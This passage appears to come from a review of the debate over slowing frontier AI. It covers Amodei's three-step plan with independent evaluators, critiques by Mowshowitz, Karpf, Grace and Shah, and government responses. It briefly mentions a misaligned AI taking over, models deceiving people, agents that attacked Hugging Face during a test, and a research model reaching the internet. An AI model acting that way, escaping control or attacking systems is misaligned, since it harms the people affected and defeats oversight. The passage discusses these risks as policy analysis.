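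Grace warns that the numbers are invented, and they leave a lot out. Extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI, and two careful builders might both benefit from succeeding. Real companies also choose how fast to go, and a company that stops for six weeks risks much less than one that gives up. Grace also thinks slowing down doesn't require a treaty. If more people came to believe the danger was real, many would hold back for their own sakes, and others would follow to avoid disapproval.

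Shah had two objections to slowing AI down. Slowing down increases overhangs, which could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later. And, like the shaming that Alexander warned against, it probably affects the developers who care most about safety more than it affects others. The second objection applies to a voluntary pause almost by definition. A law can avoid this problem only if it also covers companies that don't think their systems are dangerous.

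### Amodei's plan for coordination

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it, with about the same access as employees, to check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout, but more slowly.

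He thinks a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anybody or carry out attacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is close to Christiano's view that time gained later is worth more. Soares would presumably answer that a pause in 2023 could also have helped, by giving researchers more time for slow conceptual work.

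Other companies quickly agreed. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the call and thought companies could withhold what they develop from the public, but he expected research to continue at the same speed. Withholding releases would not have stopped the incidents that worried Amodei, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test and the model that reached the internet in September was a research model. Withholding a model protects people from those who would misuse it, but the company can still use it to build the next one.

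Evaluators are a sensible place to start, because companies have little reason to trust an agreement if they can't check on each other. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says the companies have not kept all of it. They have trade secrets to protect, and so far they have given evaluators less access than an employee would have. Amodei also promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz complains that he has not explained how Anthropic would find that out.

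Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that when Amodei called for the race to slow down, Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. A limit on every developer's speed would help preserve Anthropic's lead. This is a reason to distrust Amodei as a judge of the rules, but his proposal could still be right, and Amodei also says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

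Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also run into legal trouble, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. In November he called for laws that would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until their safeguards had improved to match.

Governments have so far shown little interest in a slowdown. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed in September covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. That description has some basis, because Amodei also wants tighter limits on selling advanced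 chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not slow development.

Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country, since the objection about China would then disappear. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is big enough to allow more caution than Amodei recommends. Amodei puts that lead at six to twelve months at most, which would leave room for several delays as long as the one in November. Anthropic would need nine to seventeen such delays to gain the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, and its competitors would have to wait as well.
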